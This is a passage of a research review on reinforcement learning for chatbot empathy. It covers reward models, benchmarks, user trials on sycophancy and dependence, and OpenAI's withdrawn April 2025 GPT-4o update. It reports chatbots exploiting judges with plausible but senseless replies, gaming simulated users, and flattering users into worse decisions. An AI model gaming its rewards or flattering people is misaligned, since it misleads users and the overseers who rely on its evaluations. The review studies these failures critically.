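That second reward produced a similar reversal. The researchers trained two judges to recognise human writing, one from a single message and the other from the message and the conversation before it. The single-message judge was slightly more accurate on ordinary examples (91% against 89%) and far more accurate on deliberately difficult ones (91% against 31%), which the researchers had collected from earlier attempts to fool a judge. But the chatbot exploited it heavily by producing natural-sounding messages that made little sense in context. Only the judge that saw the conversation was usable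 for training.

Both reversals involve one team's models, and the second concerns human-likeness rather than empathy. Still, they show in practice what the theory of over-optimisation predicts.

The finished chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated support conversations, while the original Qwen3-32B succeeded in none. Language models played the users and scored the results. But the chatbot's score fell from 45 to 35 on a test of memory for the conversation, awareness of time and common sense. An earlier stage of imitation training on conversations caused the drop, and reinforcement learning reversed only part of it.

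Zhang and colleagues didn't simply ask people to rate empathy because they think annotators would drift towards their own preferences and users often can't say what they need. For example, someone who normally likes enthusiasm may want calm, practical help under stress. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer each user's needs and write replies of varying quality, and the annotator responsible for the original dialogue then checked the results. None of these reinforcement learning projects came closer to asking a recipient, but this check is different from asking someone in distress whether a reply helped.

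### Rewarding progress through a conversation

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies helped. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, addressed this by rewarding each reply for the progress it makes. A language model keeps track of a simulated user's unmet needs on three scales: x for being understood, y for emotional support, and z for encouragement to move forward. The distance from having every need met is:

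distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

The reward for a reply is the distance before it minus the distance after it. If a user begins 3 units short on understanding and 4 short on emotional support, the distance is 5. A reply that fully meets the emotional need reduces the distance to 3 and earns 2. If the next reply brings the need back, it loses 2. A chatbot therefore gains nothing overall by upsetting a user and then soothing them. It also can't earn points for a poor reply just because earlier ones left the user in a good mood.

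The method combines this immediate reward with later progress in the conversation, since a question may help only after the user answers it. On EMPA, a benchmark of long support conversations that several of the same researchers had built, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 15.7 to 58.2. A standard method that used the same information but gave the whole conversation one score reached 28.2.

The gains were much smaller on tests outside the training environment. The same model gained 2.7 points on EmoBench, which tests understanding of emotions, and 1.3 on EQ-Bench, another emotional-intelligence test. The model may have learned mainly how to hold supportive conversations, which those tests hardly measure, or what EMPA's scoring rewards.

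Replacing the language model that scored the training conversations made little difference. With three different judges, each chatbot's final EMPA scores stayed within 2.7 points of one another. But all three judges applied the same definition of a user's needs, so comparing them can't show whether that definition leaves something out.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the reply

In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the chatbot write out three steps before replying: what the person's problem is, how they feel, and which kind of support to offer. Sometimes it could also see a photograph of the person's face. Twenty trained annotators labelled such steps as right or wrong and compared pairs of replies, and the researchers used these labels to train a reward model.

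The chatbot earned 0.5 for each step judged correct, 0.5 if its reply was at least as good as a reference, and 1 for including all the required parts. Reply quality therefore accounted for only a sixth of the maximum reward. The idea is that a chatbot that correctly works out what someone needs will write a better reply, and that sound reasoning is harder to fake than a sympathetic phrase.

The reward model detected 67% of the mistakes that annotators had found in the first step, but only 30% of those about the person's emotions and 43% of those about the kind of support. For the replies, it chose among four possible verdicts and matched the annotators 62% of the time.

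GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rated the finished chatbot 92.7 out of 100 for empathy, barely above the 91.2 for the original model with a simple prompt. The chatbot improved more in how human it sounded and in conversations with simulated users, where its score rose from 72.5 to 85.1. However, its safety score was 91.6, compared with 98.8 for the original.

Reinforcement learning alone may not have caused that loss. Merely instructing the original model to follow the three steps reduced its safety score to 93.3. A version trained with reinforcement learning but without a penalty for repetitive replies scored 96.3. Adding the penalty increased empathy by 1.7 points and diversity by 10.6 but reduced safety by 4.6. Perhaps safety fell because safety guidance needs repetition, but the study doesn't establish this. The reward had no separate term for safety, so it didn't directly penalize the decline.

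### A scoring guide that changes with the conversation

A user may need comfort at first and practical help later, but most empathy rewards apply the same standard throughout the conversation. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) built a model that writes a new scoring rubric for every turn. They call it CARE, but it is unrelated to the patient questionnaire of the same name.

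The rubric generator divides the weight among understanding the person, responding to their feelings and helping them move forward, and lists specific criteria for each. Another language model scores the reply on those criteria, and the weighted average of the scores is the reward. In one example, where the user faced a possible break-up, the weights were 0.40 for understanding, 0.35 for responding to feelings and 0.25 for helping the user move forward.

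The researchers trained the generator partly on 2,800 pairs of replies from support conversations, with three people judging each pair. Before this stage, its rubrics gave most weight to understanding at every turn. Afterwards, they emphasised feelings early in a conversation and understanding from about the eighth turn, which suggests the judges wanted comfort before analysis.

Even then, the rubrics only partly reproduced human choices. In 166 new pairs of replies, they scored the reply people preferred higher than the other in 59% of pairs, lower in 29%, and the same in the rest. A chatbot could therefore often earn rewards for things people don't want.

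### The same training methods under new judges

Huang and colleagues also retested earlier methods, using three newer language models as judges. All the chatbots in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the scores from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5, in that order. SentientBench uses the kind of simulated user that trained RLVER, and EMPA supplied the training environment for MICA. Huang and colleagues reproduced the MICA model themselves.

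| Chatbot | SentientBench | EQBench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9 / 8 / 32 | 43 / 43 / 32 | 15 / 16 / 23 |
| RLVER | 47 / 53 / 65 | 44 / 44 / 32 | 26 / 15 / 19 |
| MICA | 79 / 84 / 83 | 51 / 52 / 35 | 52 / 28 / 25 |
| RLVER with the rubric generator | 91 / 99 / 97 | 56 / 60 / 38 | 96 / 84 / 38 |

RLVER kept a large advantage over the original model on SentientBench, but almost none of it carried over to the other benchmarks. On EQBench3, which tests emotional intelligence through role-play and analysis, it scored nearly the same as the original model. On EMPA, two of the three judges scored it lower than the original. RLVER seems to have learned to please one kind of simulated user more than to support people in general.

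MICA transferred better, with large gains on SentientBench despite being trained in a different environment. But its gain on EMPA depended on the judge, ranging from 37 points with DeepSeek to 2 with GPT-5.5. The rubric generator's gain on EMPA varied in the same way, from about 80 points to 15. An improvement on these benchmarks therefore means little unless the researchers name the judge.

Fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology then compared replies from the three trained chatbots, without knowing which chatbot wrote which reply, and picked the best. They chose the rubric-trained chatbot 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. Picking at random would give each about 33%, so this result is better evidence for the rubric generator than any of the benchmark scores.

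The same result casts doubt on the benchmarks' ranking of the other two. MICA scored well above RLVER on SentientBench under every judge, yet the annotators picked the two almost equally often. The comparison recorded only first choices, so MICA could have come second more often. Even so, readers may notice little difference between two chatbots whose benchmark scores are far apart.

The gains reported for these methods are in ratings by language models, simulated users or annotators reading somebody else's conversation, not by people who had sought support and received these replies. Reinforcement learning can clearly raise judged empathy by a lot, but these experiments don't show that the people receiving the replies would also find them more empathetic.

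### What each remedy fixes

Length control addresses the failure that ruined training with Echo-N1's scalar reward model. It would not fix the loss of accuracy in the warm models, whose replies were shorter than those of the original models. A length penalty could make that problem slightly worse, because the longer replies in that study contained fewer errors.

Reference answers and all-or-nothing rewards generally make a reward model harder to exploit. In the Echo-N1 experiments, the chatbot began to exploit the scalar reward model after about 3,000 training samples, or about 4,000 when reference answers were added. All-or-nothing rewards also delayed exploitation. The delay helps a developer who stops training early, but neither change fixed a reward model that had learned to reward the wrong thing.

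More detailed rubrics address a different problem, which is rewarding the wrong kind of support for the moment. In the rubric experiments, a scalar reward model produced a chatbot that scored 23 on SentientBench under DeepSeek. Rubrics with a fixed list of six criteria reached 42, rubrics with changing criteria but equal weights reached 64, and rubrics in which both the criteria and the weights changed reached 91. Most of the benefit seems to come from criteria written for the situation. A list of general virtues such as validation and encouragement is easier to satisfy with stock phrases.

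Having experts write or check the rubrics could improve them further but would not make them reflect recipients' views. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, experts agreed well with one another but poorly with the people who had received the replies. Rubrics also cover only what someone thinks to include. The rubric generator's three headings don't mention factual accuracy or danger, so these affect the score only if the generator happens to write a criterion about them.

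A separate reward for accuracy would directly target the problem in the warm models. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of skilled therapists disagreeing warmly but honestly. They didn't test either idea and consider it an open question whether they would preserve both qualities.

How a developer combines the two rewards would matter. Suppose a comforting but false answer scores 0.9 for empathy and 0 for accuracy, and a plainer, correct one scores 0.5 and 1. If the total is empathy plus 0.3 times accuracy, the false answer scores higher, at 0.9 to 0.8. Multiplying the two scores instead gives 0 for the false answer and 0.5 for the correct one, so a high empathy score can't make up for the error. Echo-N1's developers used a similar rule to train their generative judge, which received no reward for a wrong verdict however well it had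 reasoned. When the reward left out the quality of the reasoning, the judge's performance on new examples got worse as training went on.

The same approach could protect safety, for example by giving no reward to a reply that ignores a hint of suicide. PEER's safety score fell while its empathy score rose, which shows why a developer might want this. But each gate needs a reliable checker, and checking a fact about medication is much easier than checking whether a user is right to blame a sister for a family quarrel. The chatbot could also learn to exploit a faulty checker.

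Ratings from recipients would correct onlookers' mistakes about how a reply feels, but they wouldn't solve the problem of users who want the wrong thing. Some of RLVER's simulated users reward the chatbot for agreeing that they did nothing wrong, and real users might do the same. Recipients' ratings would therefore need a separate check on accuracy at least as much as onlookers' ratings do.

In principle, rewards based on outcomes improve most on rated empathy, since they depend on what a reply changes rather than how it sounds. MICA's reward takes this form, but its outcome is a language model's estimate of an imaginary person's needs. Using a real person's sleep, mood or decision to seek help instead would make the reward much more meaningful, but also slower to collect and noisier.

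Some results suggest that training for empathy doesn't have to make a model less accurate. Echo-N1 scored 42.7 on a test of factual questions in Chinese just before reinforcement learning and 42.6 after it. The rubric generator improved coding scores for all four models tested and left mathematics scores about the same. But the warm models also did well on general tests, and their errors increased most when users were sad or mistaken. To show convincingly that empathy training preserves accuracy, researchers would need to test a chatbot trained on an empathy reward with the same questions, including the same expressions of sadness and false beliefs, and find that its answers were as accurate as before.

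## Trials that measure what happens to users

Trials that follow users can show whether more empathic replies leave them better off. They measure four kinds of outcome: short-term comfort, such as mood after a chat; behaviour, such as exercising or apologising; symptoms, such as depression scores; and dependence, such as distress at losing access to the chatbot. These outcomes don't always improve together. For example, a reply could comfort a bereaved user tonight without helping her sleep, and make her less likely to ring a friend.

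Trials also differ in how they connect felt empathy to these outcomes. Many report an average empathy score and an average improvement, which doesn't show that the people who felt most understood improved most. Trials that check whether early empathy scores predict later improvement are more informative. Trials that randomly assign people to chatbots that differ in how understood they make users feel, and then compare outcomes, are better still. None of the trials below tested a chatbot trained on empathy ratings, so their evidence about such training is indirect.

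### How few studies reach health outcomes

*Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 experiments, published by the end of 2023, that varied how well a health chatbot communicated. Empathic responses were the most common feature, appearing in 18 studies. Others tried small talk, humour or having the chatbot disclose things about itself. The effects below are in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

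| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' evaluations of the chatbot | 26 | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes | 15 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use of the chatbot, or intention to use it | 13 | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes | 5 | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

Only three studies had health data that the researchers could pool. Leaving out one of them raises the health effect to 0.44, and leaving out another lowers it to zero. The "health outcomes" were mostly intentions, such as planning to cook a recommended recipe or get vaccinated.

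The psychological effect looks more encouraging, but it covers emotions, stress and feelings of being supported or validated. Feeling validated is very close to felt empathy, so it isn't independent evidence that felt empathy helps. Qin and colleagues also rated 11 of the 25 pooled studies at high risk of bias and only one at low risk.

### A coaching chatbot with and without empathy

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, tried to vary empathy alone. They built three WhatsApp chatbots on GPT-4o to coach inactive people who wanted to exercise more. All three began with a planning session, then checked in every 48 hours to ask how the user had been, whether they had done the agreed exercise and how they had felt while doing it.

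The non-empathetic version was instructed not to express empathy. The standard version was instructed to be empathetic in GPT-4o's own way. The empathetic version added a system based on a study of how health professionals reply to patients. This system looked for cues in each message, such as "I could have done better", chose a type of response that professionals often give to that cue, and prompted GPT-4o to use it. It most often chose acceptance, which included praise such as "It looks like you are making great progress".

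The study lasted six weeks. Users switched versions every week, in one of three orders, so each person was due to use each version twice. Of the 33 people who enrolled, the researchers analysed data from 13, mostly women in their twenties. Users reported their own step counts.

| Average result | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Change in daily steps during the week | −96 | +82 | +99 |
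| Intention to follow the advice (1–5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in being able to follow it (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness of the advice (1–5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Users' weekly rating of the chatbot as empathetic | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Users' daily step count rose by about 69 with each day in the study, whichever version they used. Li and colleagues suggest that this was partly because users expected the chatbot to ask whether they had exercised. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the rise could also have had other causes.

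The main evidence for a benefit from empathy is that intention to follow the advice and confidence in doing so rose faster with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one, by 0.011 points a day on each scale. That difference would add up to nearly half a point over six weeks, but nobody used one version for that long. The result therefore means only that the empathetic version compared better with the non-empathetic one late in the study than early on. The p-values were 0.031 and 0.047, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing all four measures on the check-in form.

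Of the 18 people who dropped out, nine had last used the non-empathetic version, six the standard one and three the empathetic one. With so few dropouts, a split this uneven could easily arise by chance.

### What the coaching trial says about ratings

Some users rated the non-empathetic chatbot the most empathetic of the three, and many of those interviewed afterwards hadn't noticed any difference. To check that the versions differed, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro use EPITOME to score 237 of the conversations. The non-empathetic version scored significantly lower on all three dimensions, but the standard and empathetic versions didn't differ significantly.

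Li and colleagues conclude that empathy can motivate people who don't consciously notice it. If so, the trial is evidence that empathy is a worthwhile goal but that users' ratings are a poor way to measure it. Those ratings showed no clear difference in empathy between the two versions and slightly favoured the non-empathetic one on usefulness. A developer who relied on them might have dropped a feature that was helping people stick to their plans.

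The ratings may also have reflected how long people had been using the chatbot. Empathy ratings rose by about 0.24 points with each week of the study, an increase just short of statistical significance. At that rate, a week and a half of familiarity would raise the score as much as switching from the non-empathetic to the empathetic version. Raters who see a single reply can't take familiarity into account.

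The trial provides stronger evidence against relying on users' ratings than for empathy. It shows fairly clearly that users can miss a difference that a model with written criteria detects. The evidence that this difference helped users is much weaker, and there is no reliable evidence that it made them walk more. The empathetic version could also prompt longer conversations, so any benefit may have come from the extra attention or the praise.

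Conversations that Gemini scored higher for emotional reactions tended to get higher ratings for usefulness (a correlation of 0.25), intention (0.16) and confidence (0.14). These correlations are weak, and they look more certain than they are because the same people contributed many conversations. The researchers didn't correlate the scores with steps, so the trial doesn't show whether an onlooker's empathy score, even one that detects the right differences, predicts behaviour.

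The same wording might help a user at some times and not others. One participant liked the empathetic version when her stress was manageable, but its reflective questions overwhelmed her when she was very stressed.

### Advice that agrees with the user

A rating is a safe target only if the replies users like more don't leave them worse off. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in which users liked some replies more but were left worse off by them. The experiments concerned conflicts with other people, where an adviser can take the user's side or point out the user's part in the problem.

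In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit forum readers had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed that person's actions or agreed with those readers. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to challenge users' actions or to endorse them about as often as leading commercial models did.

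The table shows how the group that received agreement differed from the other group, on seven-point scales. The quality figures are regression estimates.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) | +0.90 |
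| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) | +0.46 |

Agreement also raised trust by 6% to 9% and the intention to return for similar advice by 13%. Participants reported their own willingness to repair, but they also wrote letters to the other person. In these letters, 50% of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

This is likely because the agreeing replies mentioned the other person less often and said less about their point of view. Participants often described the agreeing chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they may not have noticed this.

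Asking recipients instead of onlookers wouldn't solve this problem, because people who had discussed their own conflicts also rated the agreeing chatbot above the challenging one. The preference was modest, and the reported confidence interval implies that a randomly chosen rating of the agreeing chatbot would exceed one of the challenging chatbot about 59% of the time. But preference training can magnify it. In the ideal case with β at 0.1, a chatbot that originally agreed half the time would end up agreeing about 97% of the time.

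### What the advice experiments leave open

These experiments tested the effects of agreement, and nobody rated the replies for empathy. A reply can show empathy without agreeing, for example by acknowledging that a user feels hurt by her sister and still asking how the sister saw the argument. In the experiment that varied tone, a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, which supports treating empathy and agreement separately. The result suggests that warmth is harmless in such advice if the chatbot doesn't endorse the user's actions, and that making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder wouldn't help. It doesn't rule out the factual errors found in models trained for warmth, because the researchers controlled what each reply said in this experiment.

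People rated the same reply 0.64 points higher for quality when they believed a person had written it, but the stated author had no significant effect on how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A developer might therefore raise a chatbot's ratings by making it seem more human without changing the effect of its advice.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because readers often took neutral replies as agreement. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from agreement making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing. The live chats also had no outside verdict on who was at fault. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologise.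 The researchers measured reactions after a single interaction and didn't check later whether anyone made peace.

### Feeling understood for a month

A longer experiment separated feeling understood from being better off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 adults in the UK chat with a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how relationship-seeking the model was by using a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. Relationship-seeking included humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of investment in the user. The models given to the five groups ranged from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking.

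These are the average differences between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. All except the health measures are on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
| Relying on the chatbot or acting on its advice | +2.7 |
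| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Defenders of training on empathy ratings predict that people who feel understood will disclose more, follow more advice and end up healthier. Users did disclose slightly more and follow slightly more advice, but their health didn't improve. The measure of emotional health combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being, and the measure of social health combined loneliness and social connection. The confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably tiny.

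Kirk and colleagues report results for both feeling understood and health, but they didn't test whether feeling understood predicted health for individuals. Because participants were randomly assigned, the trial is still good evidence that a chatbot can make people feel more understood without making them healthier within a month. It doesn't show that feeling understood has no value. Relationship-seeking includes much more than empathy, and harm from something else, such as the false claims of personal experience, could have cancelled out a benefit from feeling understood. The participants also came from the general population, and people who are already well have less room to improve.

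Users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth, as they tired of the former and warmed to the latter. Preference data usually come from brief encounters, so they would exaggerate how much regular users like the relationship-seeking style.

Comfort also declined as signs of dependence increased. The mood lift from relationship-seeking chatbots shrank over the month, as did users' feeling of being understood. Sadness at the end of conversations grew, mainly in the last week, when users were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The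 classification is based on trends in ratings and isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

Moderate relationship-seeking produced the most engagement and attachment, while the strongest version put people off. Raters might therefore stop a developer from making a chatbot extremely effusive, but they would steer the developer towards the level at which users became most attached.

### Loneliness and dependence

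OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week study, in which they asked participants directly about felt empathy. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and talked about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked.

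At the end of the trial, people who thought the chatbot recognised and cared about their negative feelings socialised slightly more with other people, after adjusting for how much they had socialised at the start. People who thought the chatbot shared their emotions were slightly more dependent on it. Trust in the chatbot was more strongly linked to dependence, and people who saw the chatbot as a friend were more dependent and socialised less.

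These results suggest that a single empathy score could combine two perceptions, one associated with a good outcome and the other with a bad outcome. "I'm heartbroken for you" claims a shared feeling, while asking whether the sender is safe shows concern. But participants rated the chatbot's empathy at the end of the study, when the researchers also measured the outcomes, so the ratings didn't predict anything that came later. Sociable people may simply see concern more readily. Fang and colleagues describe these analyses as a source of hypotheses and report only the significant links.

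How often the chatbot used empathetic wording didn't consistently match how dependent its users were, either. A language model classified 47% of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice. After adjusting for time spent, text users were the most dependent and engaging-voice users the least, scoring 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale. Text and voice differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of empathic wording.

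Loneliness fell slightly on average, as did socialising. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But they chose how long to use it, and loneliness may have led them to use it more.

The two month-long studies disagree about whether emotional conversations make people more dependent on a chatbot. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance compared with political ones and led to slightly worse emotional health. The studies used different comparison groups and different measures, since reliance includes acting on useful advice. Neither study supports the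 assumption that regular emotional conversations with a general-purpose chatbot improve mental health.

### Symptoms and the therapeutic alliance

Trials of therapy chatbots provide better evidence that symptoms improve. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes a trial of Therabot, built at Dartmouth College with expert-written dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The 210 participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest joined a waiting list.

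According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), depression scores fell by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group, on a scale from 0 to 27. Symptoms of anxiety and disordered eating also improved more with Therabot. Users rated their alliance with it at 3.59 out of 5, similar to ratings in ordinary outpatient therapy.

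Heinz and colleagues report the alliance and the improvement side by side, which doesn't show that one produced the other. People on the waiting list had no chatbot, so the comparison can't separate the effect of empathy from the effects of therapy exercises, daily prompts and attention. To isolate empathy, a trial would need to compare Therabot with a version that has the same exercises but a plainer manner. Staff also had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and correct 13 inappropriate replies, problems that an average alliance score wouldn't reveal.

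Other research on therapy chatbots has similar gaps. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, people who felt heard, understood and emotionally safe after a week reported a stronger alliance and found the chatbot more acceptable. These favourable ratings go together, but neither alliance nor acceptability is a measure of symptoms. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found that most of the studies it reviewed reported satisfaction or usability instead of measuring alliance directly.

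*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey, found that people who reported a stronger alliance with their chatbot used it more often, though not for longer at a time. This link is hard to interpret because frequent use could mean that they were keeping up with a helpful programme or that they were becoming dependent.

*Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, measured alliance and symptoms every week for four weeks. Alliance was high from the first week and rose slightly in both groups, from 22.3 to 25.1 with psychodynamic therapy and from 21.7 to 24.2 with cognitive behavioural therapy. Because the groups had similar alliance scores, comparing them can't show what alliance contributes. A better test would use weekly measurements like these to check whether a user whose alliance rises one week has fewer symptoms the next,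 after accounting for any improvement that had already begun.

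## Evidence from deployed chatbots and crisis conversations

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and withdrew it within days. Users weren't asked about empathy, but they had received the replies themselves, so the episode is relevant to any plan to fix empathy ratings by asking recipients instead of onlookers.

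### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI already trained its models on several reward signals, covering whether replies were correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added another signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

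This can happen without anyone altering the primary signal. Suppose that signal scores an honest reply 0.6 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering one 1 point higher. If the thumbs data have 20% of the weight, the honest reply leads by 0.28 points (0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 1). If they have 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.04 points. Strong optimisation can magnify even a lead that small.

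According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy either. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

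The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between pairs of replies, and how much people used the model. The update had trained the model on some of the same kind of feedback, so a model that had learned to win approval would likely pass. The testers noticed something because they judged by a different standard.

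### What the episode says about recipients' ratings

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply just after reading it. A user who is furious with her sister may give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes her side. Any damage to the relationship comes later, and nothing links it to the reply.

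Recipients' ratings are therefore also exploitable when they record momentary approval. This fits experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred a chatbot that endorsed their side of a conflict, even though it left them less willing to make amends.

OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help when people come to regret following the advice, but less so when they never notice the problem, as may have happened in those experiments.

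The episode is weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment, and the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases. A version of the update without the thumbs signal would have been a useful comparison, but OpenAI's account doesn't include one.

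After the release, user feedback was among the signals that helped OpenAI recognise the problem within two days. Feedback can therefore be useful for detecting problems even when it is a bad thing to maximise.

### How developers now specify warmth

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block a release over problems with a model's personality or behaviour, even if user trials look good. By October 2025 it had also written detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors supported this work, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the safety of real ones.

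The company wants its models to respond empathetically to signs of delusion or mania without affirming unfounded beliefs. It also wants them to respect users' relationships with other people and to notice indirect signs of suicide risk. The bereaved sender's remark that she can't see the point of any of it is one such sign.

On emotional reliance, OpenAI distinguishes healthy engagement from exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. In its example, a user says they would rather talk to AIs than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what other people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A friendlier reply might just return the compliment. The user might prefer that, and an outside rater who scored only warmth would have little reason to object.

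Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a similar approach in *Protecting the well-being of our users*. Claude should respond to suicidal thoughts with care and compassion while directing the person to a helpline, a professional or someone they trust. Anthropic still uses human preference data to train this behaviour, but combines it with data based on its own view of Claude's ideal character. In-house experts advise on which behaviours to encourage. A separate classifier scans conversations and displays a banner with sources of help when it detects a possible crisis, so the referral doesn't depend entirely on Claude's reply.

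Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for outside researchers who want to test how chatbots affect well-being, recommends scoring several qualities separately as pass or fail instead of giving one overall score. It also recommends counting both harmful replies and needless refusals, testing conversations in which the risk grows over several turns, and reporting how well any AI grader agrees with human experts. A single empathy rating of a single reply meets almost none of these standards.

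### What clinicians made of the replies

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI, comparing the October 2025 version of GPT-5 with earlier models. Software also scored how well the new version and the previous GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's guides on separate sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic.

| Topic | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Replies in the clinicians' comparison | Compliance of previous GPT-5, scored by software | Compliance of October 2025 GPT-5, scored by software |
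|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 677 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 630 | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 507 | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' results show a real improvement, but undesired replies were still about half to three-fifths as common as with GPT-4o. OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, so these failures would be rarer in ordinary use. The announcement gives the reductions without the underlying rates, so it is hard to know how often clinicians still objected.

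The software recorded a much larger improvement. On severe symptoms, the share of non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%, even though the baseline was a newer model than GPT-4o. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the software and the clinicians had rated replies the same way, the clinicians should have found the larger improvement.

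The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different conversations. But OpenAI used its guides both to train the model and to measure it, and one would expect a gap like this if the model had learned the guides better than what clinicians want.

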